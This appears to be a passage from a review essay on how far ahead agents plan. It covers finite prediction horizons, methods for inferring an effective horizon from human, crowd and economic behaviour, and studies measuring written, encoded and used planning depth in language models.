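A shorter horizon is not always better when outcomes are random. If the contents of 75% of chests are unrelated to their labels, a chest's expected value is a quarter of its label plus a constant. The path with the highest labels is therefore still the best one, but planning gains only a quarter as much as it would with reliable labels. That smaller gain is a good reason to plan less for someone who finds thinking tiring, but not for a computer with time to spare. The courier's case was different because her longer plan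 could make her choice worse even if planning took no time or effort. Lei and colleagues also expect that people might plan more when thinking or exploring can reduce their uncertainty.

### What better beliefs would change

One fair reply in defense of foresight is that these planners have horizons that do not suit their surroundings. Looking further ahead helps the woman with the heater if she correctly believes that her colleague will never turn on the air conditioner. If she looks far ahead, she heats by 0.62 at first, then by less and less, and brings the room to exactly the temperature she wants. Her total cost over an endless task is 1.62, compared with 1.67 for a two-step window. With a one-step window, she would incur a cost of 1 at every step forever.

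Knowing the true chance of a job would also protect the courier, since she would then choose local deliveries whether she considered one day or two. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, considers planners with accurate models, for which a shorter horizon saves computation but risks a worse plan. Espinosa-Avila and Hernández-Quiroz likewise argue that more foresight is an advantage in a finite game such as dominoes.

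Correct beliefs about other players are hard to form in practice. Player 4 would need to know how far ahead each opponent looks, which nobody can observe in Huang and colleagues' game. Rampal's players are at least uncertain about their opponents' foresight, instead of assuming that it matches their own. Judging opponents' foresight is a separate skill from looking far ahead, and a measure based on horizon length doesn't capture it.

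Foresight can also make results worse when everyone has it, even if their beliefs are correct. The two far-sighted people in the office predict each other perfectly and lose 8.9 per step, compared with 1 if neither looked ahead. Neither can do better by changing only their own behavior, so each is rational in the usual sense. Similarly, in Lilico's model of a central bank, *inflation bias* grows as the bank looks further ahead. This bias is the extra inflation that results when the public expects the bank to try to boost employment. Employment in the model persists from one period to the next, so a far-sighted bank presumably sees more to gain from a boost, and the public expects more inflation.

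### Plotting loss against horizon

A researcher should therefore run the planner at many horizons and plot the performance loss against horizon length before calling a longer horizon more rational. Comparing neighbouring horizons is not enough, since the shopkeeper's results get worse and then better again within three steps. Trying every short horizon and then doubling the length each time would cover a wide range in few runs. If the loss falls over some range, a longer horizon is better there for that agent in that environment. If the loss stays flat or rises, a higher θ only means that the agent looks further ahead.

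In a game, the researcher should draw a separate curve for each plausible set of opponents' horizons, because player 4's best horizon was 6 against one set and 10 against another. The planner should also use the model and computing power it would have in practice. A plot made with a perfect model would show that the courier loses nothing by looking two days ahead, and would leave out the mistakes she can make when she has visited the port only twice.

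When only recorded data are available, Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing the horizon by *cross-validation*. They split the data into parts, plan with all but one, and score the plan on the part left out. With three parts, they chose horizons that did nearly as well as the best fixed horizon at each amount of data. They warn that a small held-out part can bias the scores, because the model estimated from it may contain too little randomness and make a myopic policy look better than it is.

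## Estimating a horizon from observed choices

Unlike an engineered controller, a person has no setting for the prediction horizon, and trained neural networks usually have none either, so researchers have to infer from behavior how far ahead these agents look. One way is to find the artificial planner whose choices best match the agent's. That planner's prediction horizon is the agent's *effective horizon*.

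### Fitting planners to choices

The procedure has five steps:

1. Build several planners with the same goals, beliefs and terminal value but different prediction horizons.
2. For each situation the agent faced, compute the probability that each planner would take each available action.
3. For each planner, multiply together the probabilities of the actions the agent actually took. The product is the planner's *likelihood*. Any adjustable parameters take the values that make it highest.
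4. Compare the planners on choices that played no part in the fitting.
5. Simulate agents with known horizons, put their choices through the same procedure, and check that it finds the right horizons.

The planners need some randomness, because otherwise a single mistake by the agent would rule out the correct planner. A common choice is the rule from quantal response equilibrium, in which the temperature $\alpha$ sets the amount of randomness.

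In this invented example, an agent is offered the earlier investment, which returns 1 at every later step, but this time in a very long task. It buys at prices of 1, 2 and 3 and refuses at 4. For an $N$-step planner with no terminal value, buying is worth $N-1$ minus the price. The table shows how well three planners fit these choices when $\alpha = 1$.

| Planner | Value of buying at prices 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Likelihood of the four choices |
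|---|---|---|
| $N=4$ | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 0.235 |
| $N=5$ | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.307 |
| $N=6$ | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.222 |

The five-step planner fits best, but only 1.3 times as well as the four-step planner, so four choices are far too few to determine the agent's horizon. The probabilities depend only on the ratio of the values to $\alpha$, so an agent that cares twice as much about every payoff and is twice as noisy would behave identically. For this reason, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) leave out the temperature when they fit planners to the moves of language models in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*.

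The planner in a set that best fits people's choices can still fit them poorly. To judge how much room for improvement remains, *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* estimates a *noise ceiling* with neural networks, which is the best fit any model could achieve given the randomness in people's choices. Choosing from a set also cannot identify a kind of behaviour that the set leaves out. Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) state this limit for their own method in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, in which a robot compares a simulated human partner with a set of level-k players and updates its estimate as they work together.

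For the same reason, the simulated agents in the last step should include some that are not truncated planners. If every simulated agent has a sharp cut-off, the check can show that the method distinguishes a horizon of 4 from a horizon of 6, but not that it would detect an agent with no cut-off.

### A cut-off or a discount factor?

The invented agent might well have no cut-off. With a discount factor $\beta$ and an unlimited window, the returns are worth $\beta + \beta^2 + \dots = \beta/(1-\beta)$ today. This sum is 3 at $\beta = 0.75$ and 4 at $\beta = 0.80$, so an agent with any discount factor between those two would also buy at 3 and refuse at 4.

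At exactly 0.80, the asset is worth 4 to both the discounter and the five-step planner. They then have the same probability of buying at every price and temperature, so it is impossible to tell them apart with any amount of data on this investment. Testing on held-out choices would not help, because both models would predict those choices equally well.

Combinations of discounting and a limited planning window can also fit the observed choices. For example, an agent with $\beta = 0.9$ and a six-step window values the asset at 3.69. With $\beta = 0.8$, any window of eight steps or more also fits.

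Offering the agent a prize of 1,000 that arrives 20 steps after it pays 1 would help separate the two explanations. A discounter with $\beta = 0.78$ values the prize at $1{,}000 \times 0.78^{20}$, or about 7, and accepts. The five-step planner refuses because the prize lies beyond its horizon. If $\alpha = 1$, a single refusal is about 280 times as likely from the planner as from the discounter. The original four choices favoured the planner by a factor of only 1.04.

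A refusal still does not show that the window is five steps long, since every agent with a window of 20 steps or fewer would refuse. To find the length, the researcher can move the prize closer. The five-step planner starts accepting when the delay falls to 4, whatever its discount factor, as long as the prize is large enough. As another check, the researcher can make the prize larger. With no noise, raising the prize from 1,000 to a million extends the longest delay the discounter accepts from 27 steps to 55, while the planner's limit stays at 4.

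### Practice at four-in-a-row

A horizon is harder to estimate from human choices, because nobody knows in advance how people value a position or which continuations they consider. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins.

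The model of a player scores positions by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a line with the fourth square free. It then builds a tree of possible continuations, always extending the line of play that currently looks best for both sides and dropping moves that look much worse than the best one. After each extension, it stops with a fixed probability. It also leaves out patterns at random, which produces blunders that look like human ones. Planning depth is the length of the best line in the finished tree, counting both players' moves, so a depth of 6 means three moves by each player.

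In games between 40 people, the model predicted 41% of the moves that were not used to fit it. Van Opheusden and colleagues compared it with 22 alternatives and found that models without some form of tree search did not predict people's choices well. They also checked that planning depth could be reliably inferred from choices. Besides the choices, response times and eye movements gave some support for the model. For example, ten players tended to look at the squares that the fitted model considered.

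To study practice, van Opheusden and colleagues had 30 people play against computer opponents in five sessions. Estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. The players gained 90 points on the Elo scale, a measure of playing strength, and the researchers attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app, estimated depth rose by about one move over 100 games.

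When 30 other people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, they planned further ahead with more time but played no better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled the benefit of deeper planning.

The estimates of depth were mostly between 4 and 6, higher than players' own accounts and some earlier studies suggest. One reason is that the model stops searching at random, often long after its choice has settled. The estimated depth falls if the model instead stops once its choice is unlikely to change. It is impossible to tell from players' moves how soon they stop searching, because searching longer without changing their choice leads to the same move. The estimated depth increases with practice under a range of stopping rules, so the evidence that practised players look further ahead is much stronger than the evidence that they look five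 or six moves ahead.

Even the increase may have another explanation. In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) place the study in an old debate about whether expertise comes mainly from recognising patterns or from searching ahead. If experts instantly recognise a winning pattern that is missing from the model, their recognition may be measured as search. Van Opheusden and colleagues cannot rule this out, although their result holds under several changes to the model. They suggest that recognition and search work together. In a memory test, experienced players were better at reconstructing the patterns the model relies on, and seeing those patterns quickly may leave more time to look ahead.

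### Games that nobody has played before

Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied how people play games they have not practiced. They invented variations on tic-tac-toe with different boards and rules. 302 people played some of these against each other, each game only once, making 9,892 moves in total.

A model that looks one move ahead predicted these moves better than one that looks about five moves ahead. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the moves people made was about 1.7 times the deeper model's and twice that of random choice. The one-move model was also the largest component of the best-fitting mixture of models in 37 of 41 games. Late in a game, deeper versions did about as well, perhaps because few legal moves remain and each is easier to follow.

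Much of the gap between an estimated depth of 1 and one of 5 or 6 may come from the models rather than from people learning to plan further ahead. Van Opheusden's players already had an estimated depth of around 5 in their first session, which included only half an hour of games against the computer. Collins and colleagues also describe their deeper model as having a more sophisticated way of valuing positions, so depth alone may not explain its poorer fit.

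The one-step model also has some foresight built in, because it gives points for blocking the opponent's line. A player who valued only wins and losses would need to look two moves ahead, to her opponent's reply, to see why a block matters. The points for blocking act as a terminal value that partly replaces this lookahead.

People who look only one move ahead when choosing a move may still think through to the end of the game when predicting who will win. Collins and colleagues asked 238 people to judge, before playing, how likely each side was to win. The participants' answers were close to those of a model that simulates about six games, usually to the end, with both sides looking only one move ahead.

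A person's effective horizon can also change with the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compares people's initial plans with those of planners that look between one and eight steps ahead. For each group of problems, the best-fitting planner was most often the one with the minimum depth needed to solve them. An estimate from the easy problems alone would have understated how far ahead the same people could plan.

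### Crowds and whole economies

Researchers sometimes estimate foresight from the movement of a group. In *Discounted Mean-Field Game model of a dense static crowd with variable information*, Butano, Appert-Rolland and Ullmo (2024) modelled experiments in which a large cylinder moved through a tightly packed, standing crowd. In their model, a cost $\tau$ units of time ahead has weight $e^{-\gamma\tau}$, so people with a higher $\gamma$ are more short-sighted.

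| What people could see | $\gamma$ | Weight of a cost one time unit ahead | What the crowd did |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faced the cylinder | 0 | 1 | stepped aside early, leaving a clear path |
| Faced in random directions | 0.5 | 0.61 | stepped aside later |
| Backs turned, asked not to anticipate | 6 | 0.002 | bunched up in front of the cylinder, which pushed them along |

According to the model's formulas, people should start moving about 2 time units before the cylinder reaches them. Their foresight time scale, $1/\gamma$, is also 2 in the middle row but only 0.17 in the bottom row.

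Butano and colleagues judged the fit by comparing maps of the crowd's density and movement, without a formal test on held-out data. For the people with their backs turned, they also doubled two other parameters, so $\gamma$ does not explain the whole difference. The discount factor stands in for what these people cannot see, since turning their backs on the cylinder does not make them care less about being hit by it. The experimenters knew this because they had told people which way to face, but someone who had only the recordings might have concluded that the crowd was impatient.

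A series of estimates in economics builds on the model in Woodford's *Monetary Policy Analysis when Planning Horizons are Finite* (2018). Woodford borrowed the design of chess and Go programs. In the model, households and firms plan over a moving window of $k$ periods. Beyond the window, they rely on a terminal value learned from experience, which depends on only a few features of the situation. To keep the calculation finite, each planner also assumes that other people will look less far ahead than she does.

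In *Short-term Planning, Monetary Policy, and Macroeconomic Persistence*, López-Salido, Gust and Herbst (2021) fitted this model to US output growth, inflation and interest rates from 1966 to 2007. They assumed that a share $(1-\rho)\rho^j$ of households and firms look $j$ quarters beyond the current one, and estimated $\rho$ at about 0.5. At that value, 50% would plan only for the current quarter, 25% would also plan for the next one, and fewer than 0.5% would look two years or more ahead. These shares depend on other assumptions. When the researchers let firms and households learn at different speeds, $\rho$ rose to 0.69, which would mean that only 31% plan for the current quarter alone.

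In this model, too, a cut-off can be hard to tell from a discount factor. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the share of people whose window reaches $s$ quarters ahead is $0.5^s$. The effect on output of an interest-rate change expected $s$ quarters from now shrinks in the same proportion. The economy therefore responds as if one household discounted the future smoothly, although everybody in the model has a sharp cut-off. Pooling many people's choices could hide their cut-offs in the same way.

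López-Salido and colleagues compared their model with several others, using a measure of fit that penalises needless flexibility. Higher (less negative) numbers are better.

| Model | Fit |
|---|---|
| Unlimited foresight | −753.6 |
| Mixed horizons | −714.6 |
| Everyone plans for the current quarter only | −718.1 |
| Everyone plans for the current quarter and the next | −710.6 |
| Everyone plans for five quarters | −725.6 |
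| Habits in spending, prices tied to past inflation, weak response to expected inflation | −714.8 |

The data clearly favour short horizons over the standard model of unlimited foresight. They don't show that horizons differ between people, since a single horizon of two quarters fits slightly better than the mixture. In the last row, a model with no planning cut-off fits as well as the one with mixed horizons, which is a bigger problem for measuring foresight. Output and inflation change slowly in both models, in the mixed-horizon model because people are slow to update their terminal values, and in the model with no cut-off because of habit and past prices.

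### Habits, stored values and unknown goals

Better-chosen situations can separate some of these explanations. The next table compares the invented investor with two other agents that make the same four choices. One looks only two steps ahead but has learned from experience to assign a value of 2.5 to owning the asset at the end of those two steps. The other doesn't plan and habitually buys anything that costs 3 or less.

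| Agent | Highest whole-number price it pays for a return of 1 per step | The same, after the return doubles to 2 | Pays 1 for a prize of 1,000 in 20 steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-step window | 3 | 7 | no |
| No cut-off, $\beta = 0.78$ | 3 | 7 | yes |
| Two-step window, stored value of 2.5 | 3 | 4 | no |
| Habit | 3 | 3 | yes |

Doubling the return shows which agents recalculate. The agent with the stored value sees that its next payment will be 2 instead of 1, but it has not yet updated the rest of that value. After more experience with the new returns, it would pay higher prices too, so the test works best immediately after the change. Most studies of human planning don't include an agent like the one in the bottom row among their candidate models. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes tree search as the primary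 framework in the field. A researcher who fits only search models will find a search depth even for someone acting out of habit.

Noise can cause a different mistake. In the treasure-chest experiments of Lei and colleagues, people seem to have looked just as far ahead when outcomes became more random, but a fit that held the noise fixed might have given a shorter horizon.

All of these methods also assume that the researcher knows what the agent wants, which is not quite true even in a board game. Collins and colleagues let players offer each other a draw, and found that players were more willing to reject one and play on if the game seemed fun, even when their expected winnings were slightly lower. A researcher who fits a model assuming that players care only about winnings has to explain such choices as noise or poor foresight.

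The hardest case is an agent that cares about outcomes only as far ahead as the supposed planning window reaches. Suppose the investor will leave after five steps and doesn't care what happens afterwards. It will pay up to 3 for the asset, up to 7 if the return doubles, and nothing for the distant prize, exactly like the five-step planner. An observer can tell them apart by waiting two steps. The departing investor will then have only two returns left to collect and will pay at most 1, while the planner, whose window has moved forward, will still pay up to 3.

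But if an agent cares at every moment only about the next five steps, including the current one, its choices will always match the planner's. A researcher therefore cannot tell from more choices of the same kind whether an agent fails to see the later returns or is indifferent to them. The researcher could instead tell the agent the total of those returns, in a form it can use without planning any further, and offer the asset at a price of 4 again. If the agent now buys, it cared about the later returns but had not been able to see them.

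## Measuring how far ahead language models plan

A language model can give researchers more to work with than its choices. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone who has a model's weights can also inspect the numbers it computes along the way. Researchers have used this evidence to measure three different quantities:

- *written depth* is how many steps ahead the reasoning text goes;
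- *encoded depth* is how many steps ahead someone can predict the model's output from its internal state;
- *used depth* is how many steps away a consequence can be and still change what the model does.

If a chess player talks through a line five moves deep but then chooses a first move because it looks good on its own, the written depth is five and the used depth is one. Only used depth corresponds to an agent's effective horizon.

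### Search written out in words

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues measured written depth in four-in-a-row, the game van Opheusden and colleagues had used to study people. They had 27 models play each other, four games per pair, or 1,404 games in total. Full reasoning was available for only 14 models, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. These 14 produced 9,696 *traces*, the text a model writes before it moves.

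GPT-5 turned each trace into a search tree. The moves the player considered for itself form the first level, the replies it expected from its opponent form the second, and so on. On 140 traces that a person had also converted, GPT-5 got the same maximum depth 98.6% of the time and exactly the same tree 75% of the time.

The longest line in a tree averaged 1.78 moves, counting both players' moves. Averages for individual models ranged from 1.00, meaning the model never wrote down a reply, to 3.48. The estimates for people were mostly between 4 and 6, but they are hard to compare with the models' averages because van Opheusden and colleagues inferred them from people's moves, while GPT-5 counted only moves written explicitly in a trace. For example, a model that writes "this makes two threats at once" has probably found a win two turns away, but its tree contains only one move.

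Models that searched more also won more. GPT-OSS-120B built larger trees and won more often at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one, with the same weights. The benefit seemed to come from breadth, the number of first moves a model considered. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for breadth, depth did not predict the win rate (p = 0.82). However, they had only 14 models, and those that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest benefit from depth.

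### Whether deeper search changes the move

Chen and colleagues then fitted several artificial planners to each language model's moves to find out which parts of the tree affected the choice. All the planners score a board by counting patterns for both sides, much as van Opheusden and colleagues' model does, but they differ in how they use the tree.

Suppose a trace contains two candidate moves. Move A scores 6 at first but 1 after the opponent's best reply. Move B scores 4 at first and 3 after the best reply.

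- The *full-tree* planner scores the ends of the written lines and assumes that each side picks what is best for itself. It values A at 1 and B at 3, so it prefers B.
- The *myopic* planner ignores the replies and prefers A, by 6 to 4.
- The *discount* planner gives the deeper value a weight of γ and the immediate score a weight of 1 − γ. A is then worth 6 − 5γ and B is worth 4 − γ, so it prefers A if γ is below 0.5.

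The myopic planner predicted moves better than the full-tree planner for all 13 language models with enough data. When only one planner was right, it was the myopic planner 1,236 times and the full-tree planner 512 times. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model.

Chen and colleagues repeated the fit with a more general set of board patterns to check that the result did not depend on their original choice. The myopic planner still fitted best, but γ was now 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at its high setting, and 0.44 at its medium setting. It was zero for the other ten. A few models may therefore make some use of the deeper lines.

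Language models that the myopic planner fits well can still take their opponents into account, because the planner's score includes the opponent's threats. The language models that gave those threats more weight won more games. As with the people Collins and colleagues studied, giving points for blocking partly substitutes for looking ahead to the opponent's reply.

The trees may also have been too sparse for a fair comparison. In the 140 traces converted by hand, the annotator found 800 candidate moves but only 186 replies, so most candidates had no reply. The full-tree planner then has to compare positions before and after an opponent's reply, and those after a reply will usually look worse. If a model writes out replies mainly for the move it is most likely to play, the full-tree planner will give that move a lower value, even if the model took the replies into account.

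A second experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't require scoring positions. Chen and colleagues deleted parts of three models' traces and made each model choose a move again immediately, using what was left. Deleting only the final decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. The table shows what happened when they also deleted the reasoning about one candidate move and then put some of it back.

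| Reasoning deleted along with the final decision | Moves changed when it concerned the chosen move | Moves changed when it concerned another candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| All except paragraphs that mention only the model's own first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| As above, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

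The written reasoning clearly affects the move, since deleting the part about the chosen move changed the decision in up to 60% of turns. But putting back just the shallowest paragraphs restored the original choice nearly every time, so the deeper paragraphs affected only a few percent of turns.

Deeper search could still matter in one way. The shallow paragraphs can include verdicts, such as "this move looks strong", that the model reached by working through the replies, and deleting the replies afterwards leaves those verdicts in place. A stricter test would delete each deeper line as soon as the model writes it and let the model continue without it. The fitted planners provide some evidence that the verdicts do not depend much on the replies, because otherwise the full-tree planner should have done better. But the trees are sparse, so this evidence is weaker than 13 wins out of 13 suggests.

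Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why models might write deep lines but not use them. The network may be bad at passing values back up a tree spread over a long text, or it may have learned rules of thumb in training that work without this step. Ignoring the deeper lines may also be sensible if the model often makes mistakes about positions several moves away. In that case, the short depth it uses would be like the courier's best horizon after two visits to the port, and would grow if the model tracked the board more accurately.

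### Predicting text from hidden states

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. Researchers can train a *probe*, a small separate network, to predict something about the later text from these numbers. If the probe succeeds, the hidden state contains information about that text.

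In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a probe called Tele-Lens and used it on two models and 12 kinds of task. One model was Qwen3-32B. The other was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they trained on these tasks to reason briefly and decisively. They regard its results as an upper bound on planning for the tasks. They used the probe to try to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer from the model's hidden state at each point in the reasoning.

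For the specially trained model, the correct token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time for each of the next two tokens. Accuracy fell for later tokens, especially on questions that depend on knowledge, but it stayed high further ahead on tasks where the reasoning follows a regular pattern, such as counting digits one by one. Accuracy for Qwen3-32B was much lower on every task.

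In Parity, the digit-counting task, the model must determine whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times. The next table shows how well the probes predicted the answer near the end of the count. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Point in the reasoning | Specially trained model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits left to count | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| One digit left to count | 0.51 | 0.51 |
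| All digits counted | 0.97 | 0.94 |

All the digits are in the question, so a model that looked one count ahead would know the answer with one digit left to count. Neither model showed any sign of doing this. The result seems to be evidence about calculation more than about planning, although Xu and colleagues conclude that language models have a "myopic planning horizon". Someone counting a jar of coins knows exactly what she will do until the last coin, even though she won't know until then whether the total is odd. In the same task, the specially trained model's next tokens were predictable unusually far ahead.

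Testing for exact tokens can also understate planning. A speaker may know what point she is about to make without knowing the eighth word of the sentence. Because models choose tokens partly at random, Xu and colleagues allowed the probe five guesses.

Predicting the length of the reasoning avoids both difficulties, because a model with an overall plan should represent roughly how long the plan is, whatever the wording. In the specially trained model, the probes predicted length well on Parity, but length there depends mainly on the number of digits in the question. They did badly on Cycle, a task that involves following links to find out whether two points belong to the same loop. The length of that reasoning depends on the path between the points, which is not apparent from the question.

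On commonsense and general-knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning. But on almost all tasks, these early predictions were less accurate than the answers Qwen3-32B gave without reasoning, so Xu and colleagues interpret them as a first impression rather than the outcome of a hidden plan. The predictions are still useful for deciding when the model can skip its reasoning. Skipping it whenever a prediction had high confidence eliminated reasoning on 16% of commonsense questions, and average accuracy over all the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

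How far ahead hidden states encode a model's output can also vary within a single response. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B write lists of 60 guesses at the heights of random people. Over the whole list, hidden states predicted nearby guesses much better than distant ones. But predictions of the guess three places ahead improved as the list grew. By the end, the hidden states accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in that guess for Llama, and almost all of it for Qwen.

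Yan and colleagues suggest that a prompt written by a person differs from the text a model would produce itself, so the model's plans keep shifting at first and settle as its own text accumulates. If so, a measurement near the start of a response would understate how far ahead the model plans later. Another possibility is that the lists became repetitive, since the models always chose the most probable next token, and a repetitive list is easy to predict without planning.

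### Planning a rhyme

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) makes the same objection to probes in general. If a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output far ahead, even though the model has nothing to plan. The paper counts a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the words before it.

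A simple case of planning is completing the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". To choose "an" instead of "a", the model must already represent "accountant" in some form. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models of five sizes on such sentences. The two smallest always chose "a", while the largest, with 14 billion parameters, got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. When the researchers switched off the internal features that represented the coming noun, the models became worse at choosing "an". This counts as planning by their definition, but it extends only one word past the next one.

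Rhyming couplets require more foresight because a poet has to prepare for the rhyme to make the second line end naturally. Hanna and Ameisen changed the features that represented the rhyme at the end of the first line. The larger Qwen-3 models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60% for the largest model. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed but did not make the new rhyme more likely, so these models selected a rhyme in advance without doing much to prepare for it.

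In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) show how much encoded depth can differ from used depth. They tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They first trained probes on the hidden state at the break between two rhyming lines. In the largest model of each family, that state contained information about the rhyme, which was eight tokens away on average. In ordinary text, probes trained to predict the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing common words.

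They then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched up to 63% of the second lines to the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, although the probes had found the rhyme there too. Those two models kept relying on the last word of the first line, much as someone might look back at the page when she needs a rhyme. A researcher with only the probes would have credited all three with a plan at the line break, but only Gemma was using one. (The 63% is an average over just five pairs of couplets, with individual results from 40% to 90%.)

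The best evidence of planning comes from Anthropic's Claude models. In a 2025 experiment described by Hanna and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it". The model had a representation of "rabbit" before it wrote the second line, and changing that representation changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that the newer Claude Opus 4.6 also plans to end on "rabbit", based on natural language autoencoders, which turn hidden states into readable text.

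The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that decoded text can contain false claims and depends on which layer the researchers decode. But editing the text changed the model's output in some examples, so at least part of it reflected something the model was using. The results for Claude 3.5 Haiku already show that a language model can choose its words to suit a later one. However, they concern a single line of verse and do not show whether the model could plan a month's work.

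### Tempting first steps

Researchers who know the best choice in advance can test used depth directly by making a bad first step look attractive. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions that a model answers by moving through a network of facts. To find where a film's director was born, for example, the model should go from the film to the director and then to the birthplace. A link to the film's shooting location might look more relevant because the question begins with "where", but it could be a dead end.

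For each question, the researchers provided a part of the network that contained a path to the answer. They scored every possible first step by how promising it looked, and checked where it led. A step counted as a *myopic trap* if it had one of the highest scores but made the answer unreachable or much further away. At least one other first step had to lead to the answer, so the trap was always avoidable.

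Wang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing steps:

- The step-by-step policy takes whichever step has the highest immediate score.
- Beam search keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total scores so far.
- The look-ahead policy simulates two steps, the current one and the next, and adds up their scores.
- FLARE, their own method, simulates 16 paths of up to three steps. A language model judges each path as a whole, and every first step gets the average score of the paths that pass through it. FLARE then takes the best first step and plans again.

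FLARE is therefore a form of MPC with a prediction horizon of three steps and a control horizon of one. The results in the table are averages over three sets of questions. The accuracy figures are also averages over four models (Llama 3.1 in two sizes, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) and two agent designs.

| Policy | Fell into a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error | Correct answers |
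|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 71.5% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 74.7% |
| Look-ahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 83.2% |

Beam search fell into more traps than the step-by-step policy because it also ranks paths by how promising each step looks. It still answered more questions correctly, perhaps because it recovered from mistakes twice as often. The differences in performance disappeared when the researchers forced every policy to take a correct first step, and all the policies failed when forced into a trap instead.

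With FLARE, the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, beat step-by-step GPT-4o in five of six comparisons and lost the sixth by 0.1 points. The small model could evidently judge whole paths well enough to find good ones, but the step-by-step policy does not use that ability.

The experiment's main limitation as a measurement is that it varies the horizon of the method used to control the model, not the model's own planning horizon. The step-by-step policy is short-sighted by design because it considers only immediate scores. Wang and colleagues treat this policy as a description of how language models reason, but a model that reasons freely before choosing might consider later steps without any outside planner.

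They also prove that limited look-ahead can be costly in the worst case. Imagine a series of choices between two corridors. Both are empty for as far as the planner can see, and one has a prize just beyond that point. A planner that sees $k$ steps, including the current one, has no reason to prefer the right corridor and may choose wrongly every time. If each prize is worth $R$ and the task has $H$ steps, it loses at least

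$$R \left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With a horizon of three steps in a 100-step task, the planner misses 24 prizes. With a horizon of nine, it still misses nine. Real tasks are rarely so unkind, and a planner with good terminal values would know which corridor to take.

Training can supply such values. Wang and colleagues found that FLARE succeeded in 77.8% of tasks in a simulated household, while an agent trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in 77.4%. The trained agent reasoned before acting but looked ahead only partially. A reader could not tell from the success rates alone which agent was searching ahead and which had learned what usually works.

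### What newer and closed models leave unmeasured

An agent can fail a long task for reasons other than planning too few steps ahead. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (October 2026) tested four models on problems that take between 2 and 30 actions to solve. The agents failed in most cases, and their most frequent error was trying an action whose preconditions were not met, such as opening a locked door without the key. A planner that understood the rules would avoid this error even if it looked only one step ahead. The agents also often failed to check the current state when they could have, and rarely recognised impossible problems.

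In this study, the most expensive strategies cost up to 20 to 30 times more without improving average success. That seems to conflict with the gains from FLARE. The difference may be that FLARE's network of facts lists the available steps, so it cannot simulate an impossible one. Looking further ahead is unlikely to help an agent that is wrong about which steps it can take now.

Success depended mainly on the underlying model, which is a good reason not to apply older results to current systems. The models in the four-in-a-row tournament all date from 2025 or earlier, and the four that Wang and colleagues tested on question answering date from 2024. Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in larger models, and they expect models to face more pressure to plan when they learn from the consequences of their own outputs, as in some forms of reinforcement learning. The used depth of about one move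 in DeepSeek-R1 is therefore weak evidence of how far ahead the strongest systems of late 2026 plan.

Those systems are mostly closed to outside researchers. In the four-in-a-row study, Chen and colleagues had to leave 13 of their 27 models out of the search-tree analysis, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the companies do not release full traces. The summaries they provide omit intermediate steps, so counting the moves in them would understate written depth. Measuring encoded depth requires access to hidden states, which the companies also do not release.

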